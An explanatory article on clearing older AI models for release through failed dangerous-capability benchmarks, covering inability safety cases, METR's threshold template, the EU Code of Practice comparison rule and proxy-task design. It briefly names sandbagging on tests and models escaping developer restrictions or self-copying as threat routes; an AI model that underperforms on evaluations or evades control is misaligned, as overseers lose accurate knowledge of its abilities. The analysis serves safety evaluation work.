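# Proof by non-example: arguing that an older AI model is safe to deploy because it fails dangerous-capability tests

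## The argument and its five premises

In AI, proof by non-example means inferring that a model lacks a dangerous ability because tests found no example of it. Suppose a developer gives a language model several hundred questions about laboratory protocols, such as which step of a procedure contains an error, and the model gets most of them wrong. The developer concludes that the model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, and releases it. This is one kind of what the research literature calls an inability argument, an argument that a model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it or its user tried. In proof by non-example, the evidence for that inability is a set of benchmark results.

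Google reasoned roughly this way about Gemma, its family of open-weight models (anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run or alter them). It tested *Gemma 2* (2024) with multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a separate set on chemical hazards, and judged the models' knowledge low. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same testing and the same conclusion for the next generation, but gives no score. Google published the weights, which cannot be undone. It did so also because larger open models were already available and it expected one more release to have a negligible effect on the overall risk.

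### Tests, thresholds and safety cases

A dangerous-capability test is a benchmark or exercise that measures a skill needed for serious harm, such as weapons biology, cyberattack or automated AI research. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily a dangerous one. Evaluators can rarely test for this directly, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the standard example: evaluators cannot check whether an amateur with a model's help really builds a bioweapon, so they check whether the model can help the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

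Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous skill at which their own policy requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that thresholds of this type are the most common in the industry's safety policies, but acknowledges that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first of these policies to September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more made the same promise later. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies in the industry with a published policy.

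Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Models below the relevant thresholds came under the ASL-2 standard, and those above them came under the stricter ASL-3 standard, which added protection against misuse and theft of the weights. In a 2025 report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic explained that it had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 because the model was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had also noticed some improvement on the biological proxy tasks and expected later models to approach or cross the threshold.

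Ideally, such a decision would rest on a fuller document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. The developer must show that a model is below the thresholds in its policy and also explain why a model below those thresholds poses an acceptable risk. The inability argument is part of that explanation.

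### What makes a model "older"

An older model, as the term is used here, is any model behind the frontier, which consists of the most capable models at the time. Some older models were released a year or two ago and are still in use. Others are new, because a developer may train a small, cheap model that is no more capable than what it sold last year. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, is an example. On most of the biology tests in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, it scored no higher than Claude Sonnet 4, which was released that May.

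A model's age and its distance from the frontier affect the argument differently. A model that has been public for two years has a record of real use, though users have also had that time to find better ways to prompt it and connect it to tools. A newly trained model has no such record, so the developer must rely on test scores and the model's similarity to earlier ones.

Being behind the frontier is also relative, because the frontier moves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a model that does not advance the company's capability frontier, yet is the most capable Sonnet so far. A model can trail the best of 2026 and still be well ahead of anything that existed when a developer first wrote its thresholds. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a draft template for developers with weaker models, avoids this problem by asking for scores substantially lower than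 those of human experts and of the frontier models of a fixed date, for example early 2024. That seems the right condition, because a model's harmlessness depends on how far its skill is below the dangerous level, and a rival's progress does not increase that distance.

### The five premises

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, published a template for inability arguments with six parts. Two of the six concern the search for routes to harm, and joining them leaves five premises:

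1. *Coverage*: the developer has identified the routes by which the model, or someone using it, could cause serious harm.
2. *Prerequisite*: a model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot follow those routes.
3. *Failure*: the model fails the proxy tasks, succeeding too rarely to matter.
4. *Elicitation*: the model fails because it cannot do the tasks, and neither poor prompting nor deliberate underperformance explains the result.
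5. *Persistence*: the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use.

If all five premises hold, the model could not cause serious harm by any available route, and the developer can release it without further safeguards against such harm.

Each premise can fail while the other four hold. In the example of the protocol questions, the coverage premise fails if the developer considered a novice asking a chatbot for a recipe but overlooked a trained biologist asking for help with one difficult step. The prerequisite premise fails if anyone can look up the protocol in a published paper, because a model that doesn't understand protocols could still supply whatever else the user was missing.

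The premise that the model fails the tests depends on someone deciding what score counts as failing. On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about errors in laboratory instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.69 out of 1. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives a figure of about 79% for human experts with internet access on such questions. Haiku 4.5's score was not an obvious failure, and Anthropic relied instead on the results of the other biology tests taken together and on a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored 0.74 and was already on sale under ASL-2.

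The elicitation premise concerns efforts to get a model to perform at its best, through prompting, tools, more computing or further training. A poor prompt can make a capable model look weak, and so can sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model on a test. Clymer and colleagues recommend that the developer train the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks and see whether it learns them quickly. The final premise, persistence, concerns what happens after the test. Users of an open-weight model can train it on new data, and even a model that never leaves the developer's servers may become more capable with better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

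The argument needs all five premises, so moderate confidence in each gives only weak support for the conclusion. If a developer gave each premise a 95% chance of being true, and the five were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. The other 23% is the chance that at least one premise is false, which is higher than the chance of catastrophe because the model may be harmless anyway. But Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a period of use, and a developer who wants to meet a target like that with the inability argument alone needs to be much more than 95% confident in each premise.

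### Showing presence and showing absence

The argument's logical weakness is its claim that the model "cannot" do a task. Let *S* be the set of all set-ups within a user's reach, including every prompt, combination of tools and round of further training. A single success with any set-up in *S* proves that the model can do the task, but proving that it cannot requires showing that every set-up in *S* fails. A test tries only a finite number *n* of them, and even if all *n* fail, the next one could still succeed.

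Chance makes this worse, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail many times before it works. Evaluators therefore give a model repeated tries. When Anthropic ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 32 cybersecurity challenges, it counted a challenge as solved if the model passed it at least once in 30 attempts. Haiku 4.5 solved 15, compared with 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.

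The inability argument is inductive, and no amount of testing can make it a deduction. Like concluding that a house has no mice because the traps are empty, its strength depends on how many tests were run and what they covered. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), treat the inference as a statistical test of whether the true success rate is below a stated limit. They report that several widely cited findings of "no dangerous capability" had too little data to support the policy claims attached to them. A cautious reader can treat any score as a lower bound on ability and leave a margin above it, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The UK's AI Security Institute has gone further and said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, which *International Agreements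 on AI Safety* (2025) cites with approval.

The same review reports a point by the researcher Luca Righetti that looks like the reverse: a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The two asymmetries are compatible because they concern different steps of the reasoning. A pass proves that the model can do the proxy task, but a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. A fail is weaker proof about the task, but if the model truly can't do the task, and the task is a prerequisite for helping to make a weapon, then the model can't give that help either. Google relied on this reasoning in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), where it described the knowledge tested by its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for severe harm. Righetti's version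 assumes the elicitation and prerequisite premises, which are the ones critics mostly attack.

### Inability, refusal and safeguards

A model that refuses to answer any question about pathogens scores zero on a test of pathogen knowledge, just like a model that has no such knowledge. But developers train models to refuse, and users can often bypass refusals with a clever prompt or, if they have the weights, remove them with further training. This is the main reason *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* gives for publishing results from both before and after safeguards are added. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic tested several "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse, and reported results for the version that scored highest on most of the tests.

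Clymer and colleagues use an analogy to distinguish the possible reasons for thinking a model is safe. Someone might believe a diamond is safe from a robber because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, because the robber is in jail, or because the robber does not steal. Only the first reason would still hold if the robber were free and wanted the diamond. An inability argument is the corresponding claim about a model, that it would be too weak to cause a catastrophe even if the developer removed every restriction and gave the weights away. Monitoring, filters and limits on access correspond to the jail, and a developer gives up most of them by releasing a model's weights.

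CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous even if it is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers and users intended. An obedient model will help a malicious user if it is able to, so evidence of alignment cannot make up for missing evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

### The usual ground for release in 2023 and 2024

For about two years, developers relied on their models' lack of dangerous capabilities more than on any other safety argument, mostly without stating it. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer early in 2025 that the labs were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety. This helped drive a surge in testing, with dozens of new benchmarks, red-team exercises in which experts try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. As long as models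 did badly on all of these, the results served as an unwritten safety case.

Anthropic made this argument more explicitly than most. In a 2024 post about safety cases for stronger models, it called lack of capability probably the "cleanest argument" that the models of the day would not cause a catastrophe. It added that when its early-warning tests did not trigger, this was essentially an argument that the model was not capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Buhl and colleagues found the same reasoning implicit in the safety policies then in force and sketched a safety case based on it, but they declined to claim that it would be sound even for near-term systems.

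By the time Chan spoke, models were already reaching the top of several of the relevant benchmarks. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to guard against untrustworthy models, told Transformer he expected inability arguments for the most capable models to fail within a year. In October 2025, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 safeguards, but it released Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 that month based on automated tests alone.

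## How cheap benchmarks are used to clear an older model

A developer needs a rule for deciding from test scores whether to release a model, and two public documents provide one. Under METR's template for developers with weaker models, the developer compares each score with a fixed limit. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the developer compare the whole model with another that is already on the market. Either rule can save a developer weeks of work, but the same model can pass under one and fail under the other.

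### Fixed limits

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* contains two sets of measures. The Pre-Frontier Measures consist mainly of cheap tests and apply from the day a developer adopts the policy. The Frontier Measures add much more thorough testing, along with safeguards. A developer can stay with the cheap tests as long as three conditions hold:

1. The model scores below a *general capability threshold*, a set of limits on broad benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
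2. The model scores below the *pre-hazard thresholds*, a set of limits on benchmarks related to weapons biology, cyberattack and AI research. The developer sets these well below the scores of human experts and of the frontier models of early 2024.
3. The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

The limits on general ability help with dangers that nobody thought to test, because a model that is weak across the board is unlikely to excel at one dangerous skill. But this only works if skills rise together, and specialised training can improve one skill without the others. A model trained on genetic sequences might fail school mathematics and still be good at designing proteins. METR therefore excludes such models from clearance by general benchmarks and warns that biological design tools may need their own evaluations.

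METR left the limits themselves blank for each developer to fill in. It did suggest benchmarks, with scores for comparison:

| Type of limit | Benchmark | Scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General | MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | GPT-4o 85.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, o1 91.8% |
| General | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, GPT-4o 39.0%, o1 42.6% |
| General | MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4o 76.6% |
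| General | HumanEval (short programs) | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Weapons biology | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | GPT-4o 57.4%, o1-preview 73.1%, human experts 79% |
| Weapons biology | BioLP-bench (laboratory protocols) | GPT-4o 20%, o1 33%, human experts 38.4% |
| Cyberattack | eyeballvul (finding flaws in code) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1%, Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

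Choosing a limit for ProtocolQA is fairly easy, because 45%, for example, would be well below the scores of both GPT-4o and the human experts. Other benchmarks leave less room for a limit. Experts average 38.4% on BioLP-bench and GPT-4o gets 20%, which suggests a limit of perhaps 10%. On eyeballvul, the best listed model scores 14.1%, so only a few points separate a weak model from the best models of early 2024. METR gives no human score for eyeballvul or LiveCodeBench, so the developer can compare only with other models. LiveCodeBench is also a loose proxy for AI research, since solving programming problems is a small part of that work.

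METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks only approximately measure dangerous skills, and tells developers to set their limits conservatively. Conservative limits also make up for some weakness in elicitation. On question sets, the developer may let the model reason before it answers, or take the most common of many answers (the GPT-4o score on ProtocolQA comes from 32 answers per question). If the developer includes agent benchmarks, where a model works through many steps with tools, METR asks it to do more by trying several kinds of scaffolding, training the model to use tools, and reading the transcripts for simple failures that lower the score.

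The developer runs the tests during development and before release. It also fits scaling laws, which relate training compute to test scores, to predict how much larger a model would have to be to reach a limit. It publishes the scores with each release and consults an outside auditor every few months.

If any score reaches its limit, the Frontier Measures take effect immediately. The model may still be harmless, but the developer can no longer use the benchmarks to clear it. The developer must now find tasks that are prerequisites for serious harm and show that the model cannot do them, even after the kind of effort a criminal with the weights might make, including further training on harmful tasks. METR also suggests uplift studies in which non-experts attempt safe laboratory tasks. An internal committee and an outside organisation then decide which dangerous capabilities the evidence rules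 out. For any capability not ruled out, the developer must add the required safeguards or halt development and deployment until it can.

### Comparison with an accepted model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole text, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

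That chapter has an appendix on what Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, call "similarly safe or safer" models. To use it, a developer first needs a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication. A later model also qualifies if it has completed the Code's full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has received the report.
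- The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

Developers automatically meet the knowledge condition for their own models. For another company's model, they would need all the information a full assessment requires, including the weights, which rules out most rivals' closed models.

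The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions of its own:

- After a structured search for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm.
- On relevant light-weight benchmarks, all of its scores are equal to or lower than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, for example in their architecture, tools or safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

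The developer judges these conditions separately for each type of serious harm. The Code names four types that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. A new model can therefore be similarly safe for weapons but not for cyberattack.

The benchmark condition is imprecise because it includes two allowances that the Code does not quantify. A developer may disregard a minor gain in capability if it causes no material increase in risk, so a model that scores slightly higher than the reference model may still qualify. The developer must also allow a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model, so a slightly lower score may not be enough.

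In Zacherl's (2025) *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web edition by one of the chapter's vice-chairs, the condition is that the benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk, much as METR's two sets of limits do. The official PDF, which Zacherl says prevails over his site, refers only to "relevant" benchmarks. Running both kinds would still be wise, since a developer who tested only biology could miss a gain in planning or tool use that makes the same biological knowledge more useful.

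Developers still have to run "light-weight" benchmarks carefully. The Code requires these benchmarks under the same measure as its other model evaluations, and that measure refers to an elicitation standard under which developers must match the effort that plausible misusers would make. How much of this standard applies to a short question set is debatable, but on a plain reading of the text, running each question once with a basic prompt would not be enough. This reading is an interpretation and has no official backing.

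In September 2026 the Commission's page still showed no amended version of the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July meeting where the signatories and the AI Office discussed monitoring after release, but its summary includes nothing on similarly safe models. Developers apparently still have to decide for themselves what counts as a negligible margin.

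### A worked example

Suppose a developer has sold a model since early 2025 and now wants to release a smaller one, using the earlier model as the reference. All the numbers in this table are invented. The last column shows limits a developer might have set under METR's template.

| Benchmark (score out of 100) | Reference model | New model, case A | New model, case B | Fixed limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
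| General knowledge | 82 | 78 | 78 | 70 |
| Laboratory protocols | 60 | 54 | 54 | 45 |
| Cyberattack challenges | 36 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 28 | 23 | 23 | 20 |

In case A, the new model scores four to six points lower on every benchmark. If the developer's safety margin is three points, the model meets the benchmark condition. It counts as similarly safe as long as the developer also foresees no new route to harm and knows of no relevant difference between the models.

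In case B, the new model scores 45 on the cyberattack challenges, a quarter more than the reference model. That increase is hard to call negligible, so the new model is not similarly safe for cyberattack. The developer could try to show that the extra nine points don't materially increase risk, but it would probably need the expensive tests it hoped to avoid. The model still counts as similarly safe for biological weapons, because its scores for general knowledge and laboratory protocols are still lower than the reference model's. Loss of control is less clear, since skill at breaking into computers could help a model escape its developer's restrictions. If the higher score had been in general knowledge, the model's status would be in doubt for every risk.

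Under METR's template, the developer would have to move to full evaluation in both cases, because the new model is above every fixed limit. The comparison in case A only supports the claim that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. If the developer was wrong about the old model, it will be wrong about both. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but a cautious limit will send many harmless models to full evaluation.

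Capability could also creep upwards over a series of comparisons if each model improves on the last by an amount small enough to disregard. The Code seems to prevent this, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. A model cleared by comparison may have skipped parts of that assessment, so it should not be able to serve as the next reference. This, too, is an interpretation, as the text does not mention such chains.

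### What the status spares a developer

A developer whose model counts as similarly safe or safer doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations of the risk concerned. After release, it also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the updated report it would otherwise send the AI Office every six months if the model were among its most capable.

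The developer must still look for risks, run the benchmarks, monitor the model after release, and explain to the AI Office how both models meet their conditions. It is less clear how much of its own testing the developer can drop. The Code does not explicitly exempt it from internal evaluation, although it refers to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the assessment. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, the developer does only lighter tests to confirm that the model stays within established bounds. The Code's drafters may have intended this, but METR cautions that its template may not fully comply with the Code.

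The clearance depends on the reference model keeping its own status. If the developer finds reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, it has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped. The new model can apparently stay on sale during that time, even though the original argument for its safety no longer holds. The grace period covers only the skipped work, so if the new model's own risks turn out to be unacceptable, the developer must still act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

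### A reference model that needed extra safeguards

Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 meets the Code's date condition. That includes Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because the model might have reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. Could Anthropic use Claude Opus 4 as a safe reference model for biological risk?

The Code does not exclude Claude Opus 4 as a reference model. Anthropic knows its own model well enough, so the question is whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Anthropic's own doubts may not be such grounds, because under the Code a developer that finds a risk unacceptable can add safeguards and assess it again. The relevant risk is therefore the one that remains with the safeguards in place. The glossary also specifies that these comparisons concern a single version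 of a model. The most natural reading is that Claude Opus 4 can be a reference model as Anthropic sold it, with its filters, though neither the Commission nor a court is known to have endorsed this interpretation.

On this reading, a new model with the same scores but weaker filters would not qualify as "similarly safe" under the Code, because the developer must also compare safeguards. A new model with the same scores and equally good filters could qualify, but its clearance would no longer rest on inability, since both models might be able to help with a biological weapon if someone removed the filters.

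Publishing the weights makes the problem worse. Suppose a reference model is available only through the developer's servers, but anyone can download the new model, which scores a little lower. Users could then strip out the new model's safeguards. The Code lists release strategy among the sources of risk, so the developer would have to treat the difference in release as relevant, however low the new model's benchmark scores were.

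Another weakness of the date condition is that a model from before July 2025 does not need to have passed any particular assessment. The developer only needs to have no reasonable grounds for thinking it unsafe, and less testing produces fewer such grounds. Long public use without a known incident is some reassurance, but it is also an argument from the absence of examples. A cautious developer would choose a reference model with a documented evaluation even where the Code does not require an evaluation.

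### Screening in practice

The two methods can give different results for a real model, as they do for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic compared it with Claude Sonnet 4, which was on sale before July 2025 and so meets the Code's date condition. Anthropic also knows Sonnet 4 well, having developed it. Haiku 4.5 scored lower than Sonnet 4 on ProtocolQA and the cybersecurity challenges, which points towards clearing Haiku 4.5.

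But Haiku 4.5 scored no higher than Sonnet 4 on *most* of the biology tests, while the Code requires this on *all* relevant benchmarks. To claim the status for biological risk, Anthropic would have to argue that the exceptions were within the margin of error or made no material difference. METR's template would be stricter. Haiku 4.5 scored 69% on ProtocolQA, well above GPT-4o's 57.4%, so it would exceed any limit set below the frontier of early 2024, and Anthropic would have had to do a full evaluation. The two scores may come from slightly different versions of the test, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 11 points.

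In its case for releasing the Gemma models, Google also compared them with larger open models that other companies had already released. The Code has a rule based on similar reasoning. Developers are exempt from the commitment to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

This exemption does not require the free model to be safe, so qualifying for it is much weaker evidence of safety than a comparison with an accepted reference. If the free model can help with a cyberattack, a slightly worse one may too. CADE reports that the July 2026 meeting also covered related clauses, under which a developer advances its own capabilities because competitors may have deployed unsafe systems. The AI Office said that companies should rely on such clauses only in exceptional circumstances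 and with appropriate safeguards.

A signatory that uses the Code's comparison to clear a model must justify it to the AI Office but is exempt from publishing a summary, so the public may not know. Models far behind the frontier may never need the comparison, because the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models and their close competitors. The Code's shortcut is mainly useful to large developers releasing a second-rank model, while METR's template is mainly useful to companies whose best model is still well behind the frontier.

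### Cost

A full evaluation takes much more time and expertise than a screen. For most risks and methods, Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests. The evaluators need a relevant doctorate or comparable experience, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. Unless the model is exempt, the developer must also look for independent evaluators, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

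The Code contains no corresponding estimate for light-weight benchmarks, and METR describes its tests only as low-cost. Benchmarks cost less because they involve less work. Asking 100 multiple-choice questions 32 times each produces 3,200 short answers, which a program can mark without a biologist. An uplift study in a laboratory needs participants, supervisors, equipment and a comparison group. But a screen becomes more expensive if the developer takes elicitation seriously, especially for agent benchmarks that require custom tools.

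Suppose a full evaluation takes *F* days, a screen takes *s* days, and the screen clears a fraction *q* of models. A developer that screens every model and fully evaluates only those the screen doesn't clear spends an average of *s* + (1 − *q*)*F* days per model. As an illustration, if a full evaluation takes 20 days, a screen takes 2, and the screen clears 80% of models, the average is 2 + 0.2 × 20, or 6 days. This is why a developer with many small models would want to screen them first.

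The calculation changes when it includes models cleared by mistake. Let *e* be the chance that a model cleared by the screen goes on to cause a catastrophe that a full evaluation would have prevented, and let *H* be the damage. Skipping the full evaluation saves *F* but has an expected cost of *eH*, so it can only be worthwhile if *e* is less than *F*/*H*. METR's template mentions billions of dollars in damage as one possible definition of a catastrophe. If the damage were $2 billion and a full evaluation cost $1 million, *e* would have to be below 1 in 2,000 even if the screen were free. A developer could reasonably be that confident about a model far below every limit, but not about one only a point or two below.

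## Why failing a test should mean lacking a dangerous capability

The chance that a screen mistakenly clears a dangerous model depends partly on the developer's choice of tests. A model can fail a hundred tests and still be dangerous if none of them measures a skill that an attacker would need from it. Two premises concern this choice. The coverage premise is that the developer has found the routes to serious harm, and the prerequisite premise is that each route depends on a task that the model fails.

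### From possible harms to proxy tasks

Clymer and colleagues give this work to a red team, which starts by listing strategies that a user, or the model itself, could follow if nobody restricted the model. For each strategy, the team designs a proxy task and checks that the model fails it even after fine-tuning, or further training, on human demonstrations. Clymer and colleagues give three examples:

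| Harmful outcome | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a bioweapon | Ask a chatbot for a detailed recipe | Score above 50% on questions about bioweapon development |
| A model gains destructive power on its own | Earn money and copy itself across the internet | Set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs |
| A model steals the weights of a more powerful, misaligned model | Break into the developer's servers over the network | Find flaws in a login system, given the relevant information |

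No red team will think of every strategy, so Clymer and colleagues require only that the team be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. To argue that it is, the developer has to describe the attackers, their resources and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe. The team can also test easier versions of each task. A model that fails even those is well short of the dangerous capability, and this margin of safety makes up for some of the strategies the team missed.

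The 50% in the table is only an illustration. It isn't linked to a terrorist's chance of success, as it would have to be in a real safety case.

### One branch of a cyber safety case

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what such a connection might look like for cyberattack. They start from a broad claim and split it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. Where they split a claim, or swap it for one that is easier to test, they add a side-claim that the step is legitimate. They also list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. One branch of the template runs roughly as follows:

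1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders already know.
3. It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
4. It stays below the apprentice's level on two sets of test challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
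5. It scored below that level in every test set-up that suits this attacker.

The technical non-expert might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. The challenges are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. A program can mark them by checking whether the solver found the string.

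The step from claim 1 to claim 2 leaves out novel attacks, which evaluators can't test for because nobody knows what they would be. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. They concede that harm could spread faster than a developer could respond. If the weights are public, the developer can't take the model offline, so this part of the case is weakest for open models.

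Claim 3 describes one attacker, one method and one target, and a full safety case would need to cover several such combinations. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest ones, because a model that can't enable a simple attack is unlikely to enable a harder one. That is reasonable for a weak model, but it isn't a strict rule. A skilled attacker may want help with only one narrow job, such as searching a large body of code, and a beginner could not turn that help into an attack. The template also measures help as a rise in skill, so it would miss a model that lets an apprentice launch many more attacks of the same quality. Goemans and colleagues leave the scale and frequency of attacks to further research.

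To get from claim 3 to claim 4, the developer must show that the challenges predict how useful the model would be in real attacks and that the threshold corresponds to a real level of skill. Ideally, it would have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search. Suppose non-experts solved 10% and apprentices 35% (both numbers are invented). A non-expert who reached 12% with the model's help would still be far below an apprentice, but one who reached 33% would be too close to an apprentice's level. The experiment would still be imperfect because volunteers don't have a criminal's motives or constraints. Evaluators may also be tempted to pick tasks the model does badly on, so the template includes outside validation of the task selection.

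Claim 5 covers several set-ups because people use models in different ways. In an uplift study, a person attempts the challenges with a chatbot. In an automated test, the model works as an agent with tools, either alone or with occasional hints from an evaluator. A technically skilled user could build an agent that achieves more than they could by chatting with the model, so a chatbot study alone would miss part of the risk. The lowest level of the branch consists of the scores, an independent review of them, and evidence that the evaluators got the model's best performance.

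One gap in the template is that Goemans and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that a proxy is adequate if its tasks and thresholds are adequate. They also treat each claim as true or false, though they would like later versions to attach probabilities. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary by the British government body that co-wrote the template, calls the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities. It adds that confidence should fall as scores approach the thresholds, because small errors in the tests or thresholds then matter more.

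### What makes a good proxy task

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) requires that success at the proxy task be necessary for success at the dangerous task. The proxy should be easier than the dangerous task, because a model could fail a harder proxy and still cause harm.

A calculation shows the size of the asymmetry that Righetti described, in which a fail tells the developer more than a pass. Let *d* be the chance, before the test, that a model is dangerous. Let *a* be the chance that a dangerous model fails the proxy, and *b* the chance that a harmless model fails it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after it fails is

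*ad* / (*ad* + *b*(1 − *d*)).

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before it is tested, and that dangerous models fail the test 2% of the time while safe models fail it 60% of the time. A fail then cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.4%, while a pass raises it only to about 21%. But a fail is this reassuring only because dangerous models rarely fail. If the test is a poor proxy and dangerous models fail it 30% of the time, a fail leaves the chance of danger at about 5%.

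In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) review biological-risk testing at eight AI companies and find the same asymmetry.

The most useful proxy is as difficult as it can be while still testing something the dangerous capability requires. Almost any model that could help with a weapon can answer school biology questions, so failing them would be excellent evidence of safety, but hardly any current model fails them.

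Goemans and colleagues set a weaker requirement than Barnett and Thiergart, since their proxy tasks only have to correlate with the dangerous capability or strongly predict it. This is closer to how developers reason about older models, because a model that can't spot an error in a laboratory protocol is usually weak at other laboratory questions too. But the correlation comes from past models, and specialised training could make it fail, whereas a true prerequisite would hold for any model.

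### Knowledge questions and long practical tasks

Ho and Berg found that automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One such set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), tests hazardous knowledge with questions that Ho and Berg compare to a science quiz. The questions in another, the Virology Capabilities Test, are instead about fixing problems in virology experiments, and many need tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

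*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes critics who think the quiz-like tests mostly measure whether a model can repeat information anyone could look up. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for precise accounts of how a model would increase the risk of physical harm, and for realistic tests with proper controls.

Long practical tasks are more realistic than quizzes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer's cyber tests that include 23 private capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The networks test whether the model can keep an operation going across many computers, which a quiz can't measure.

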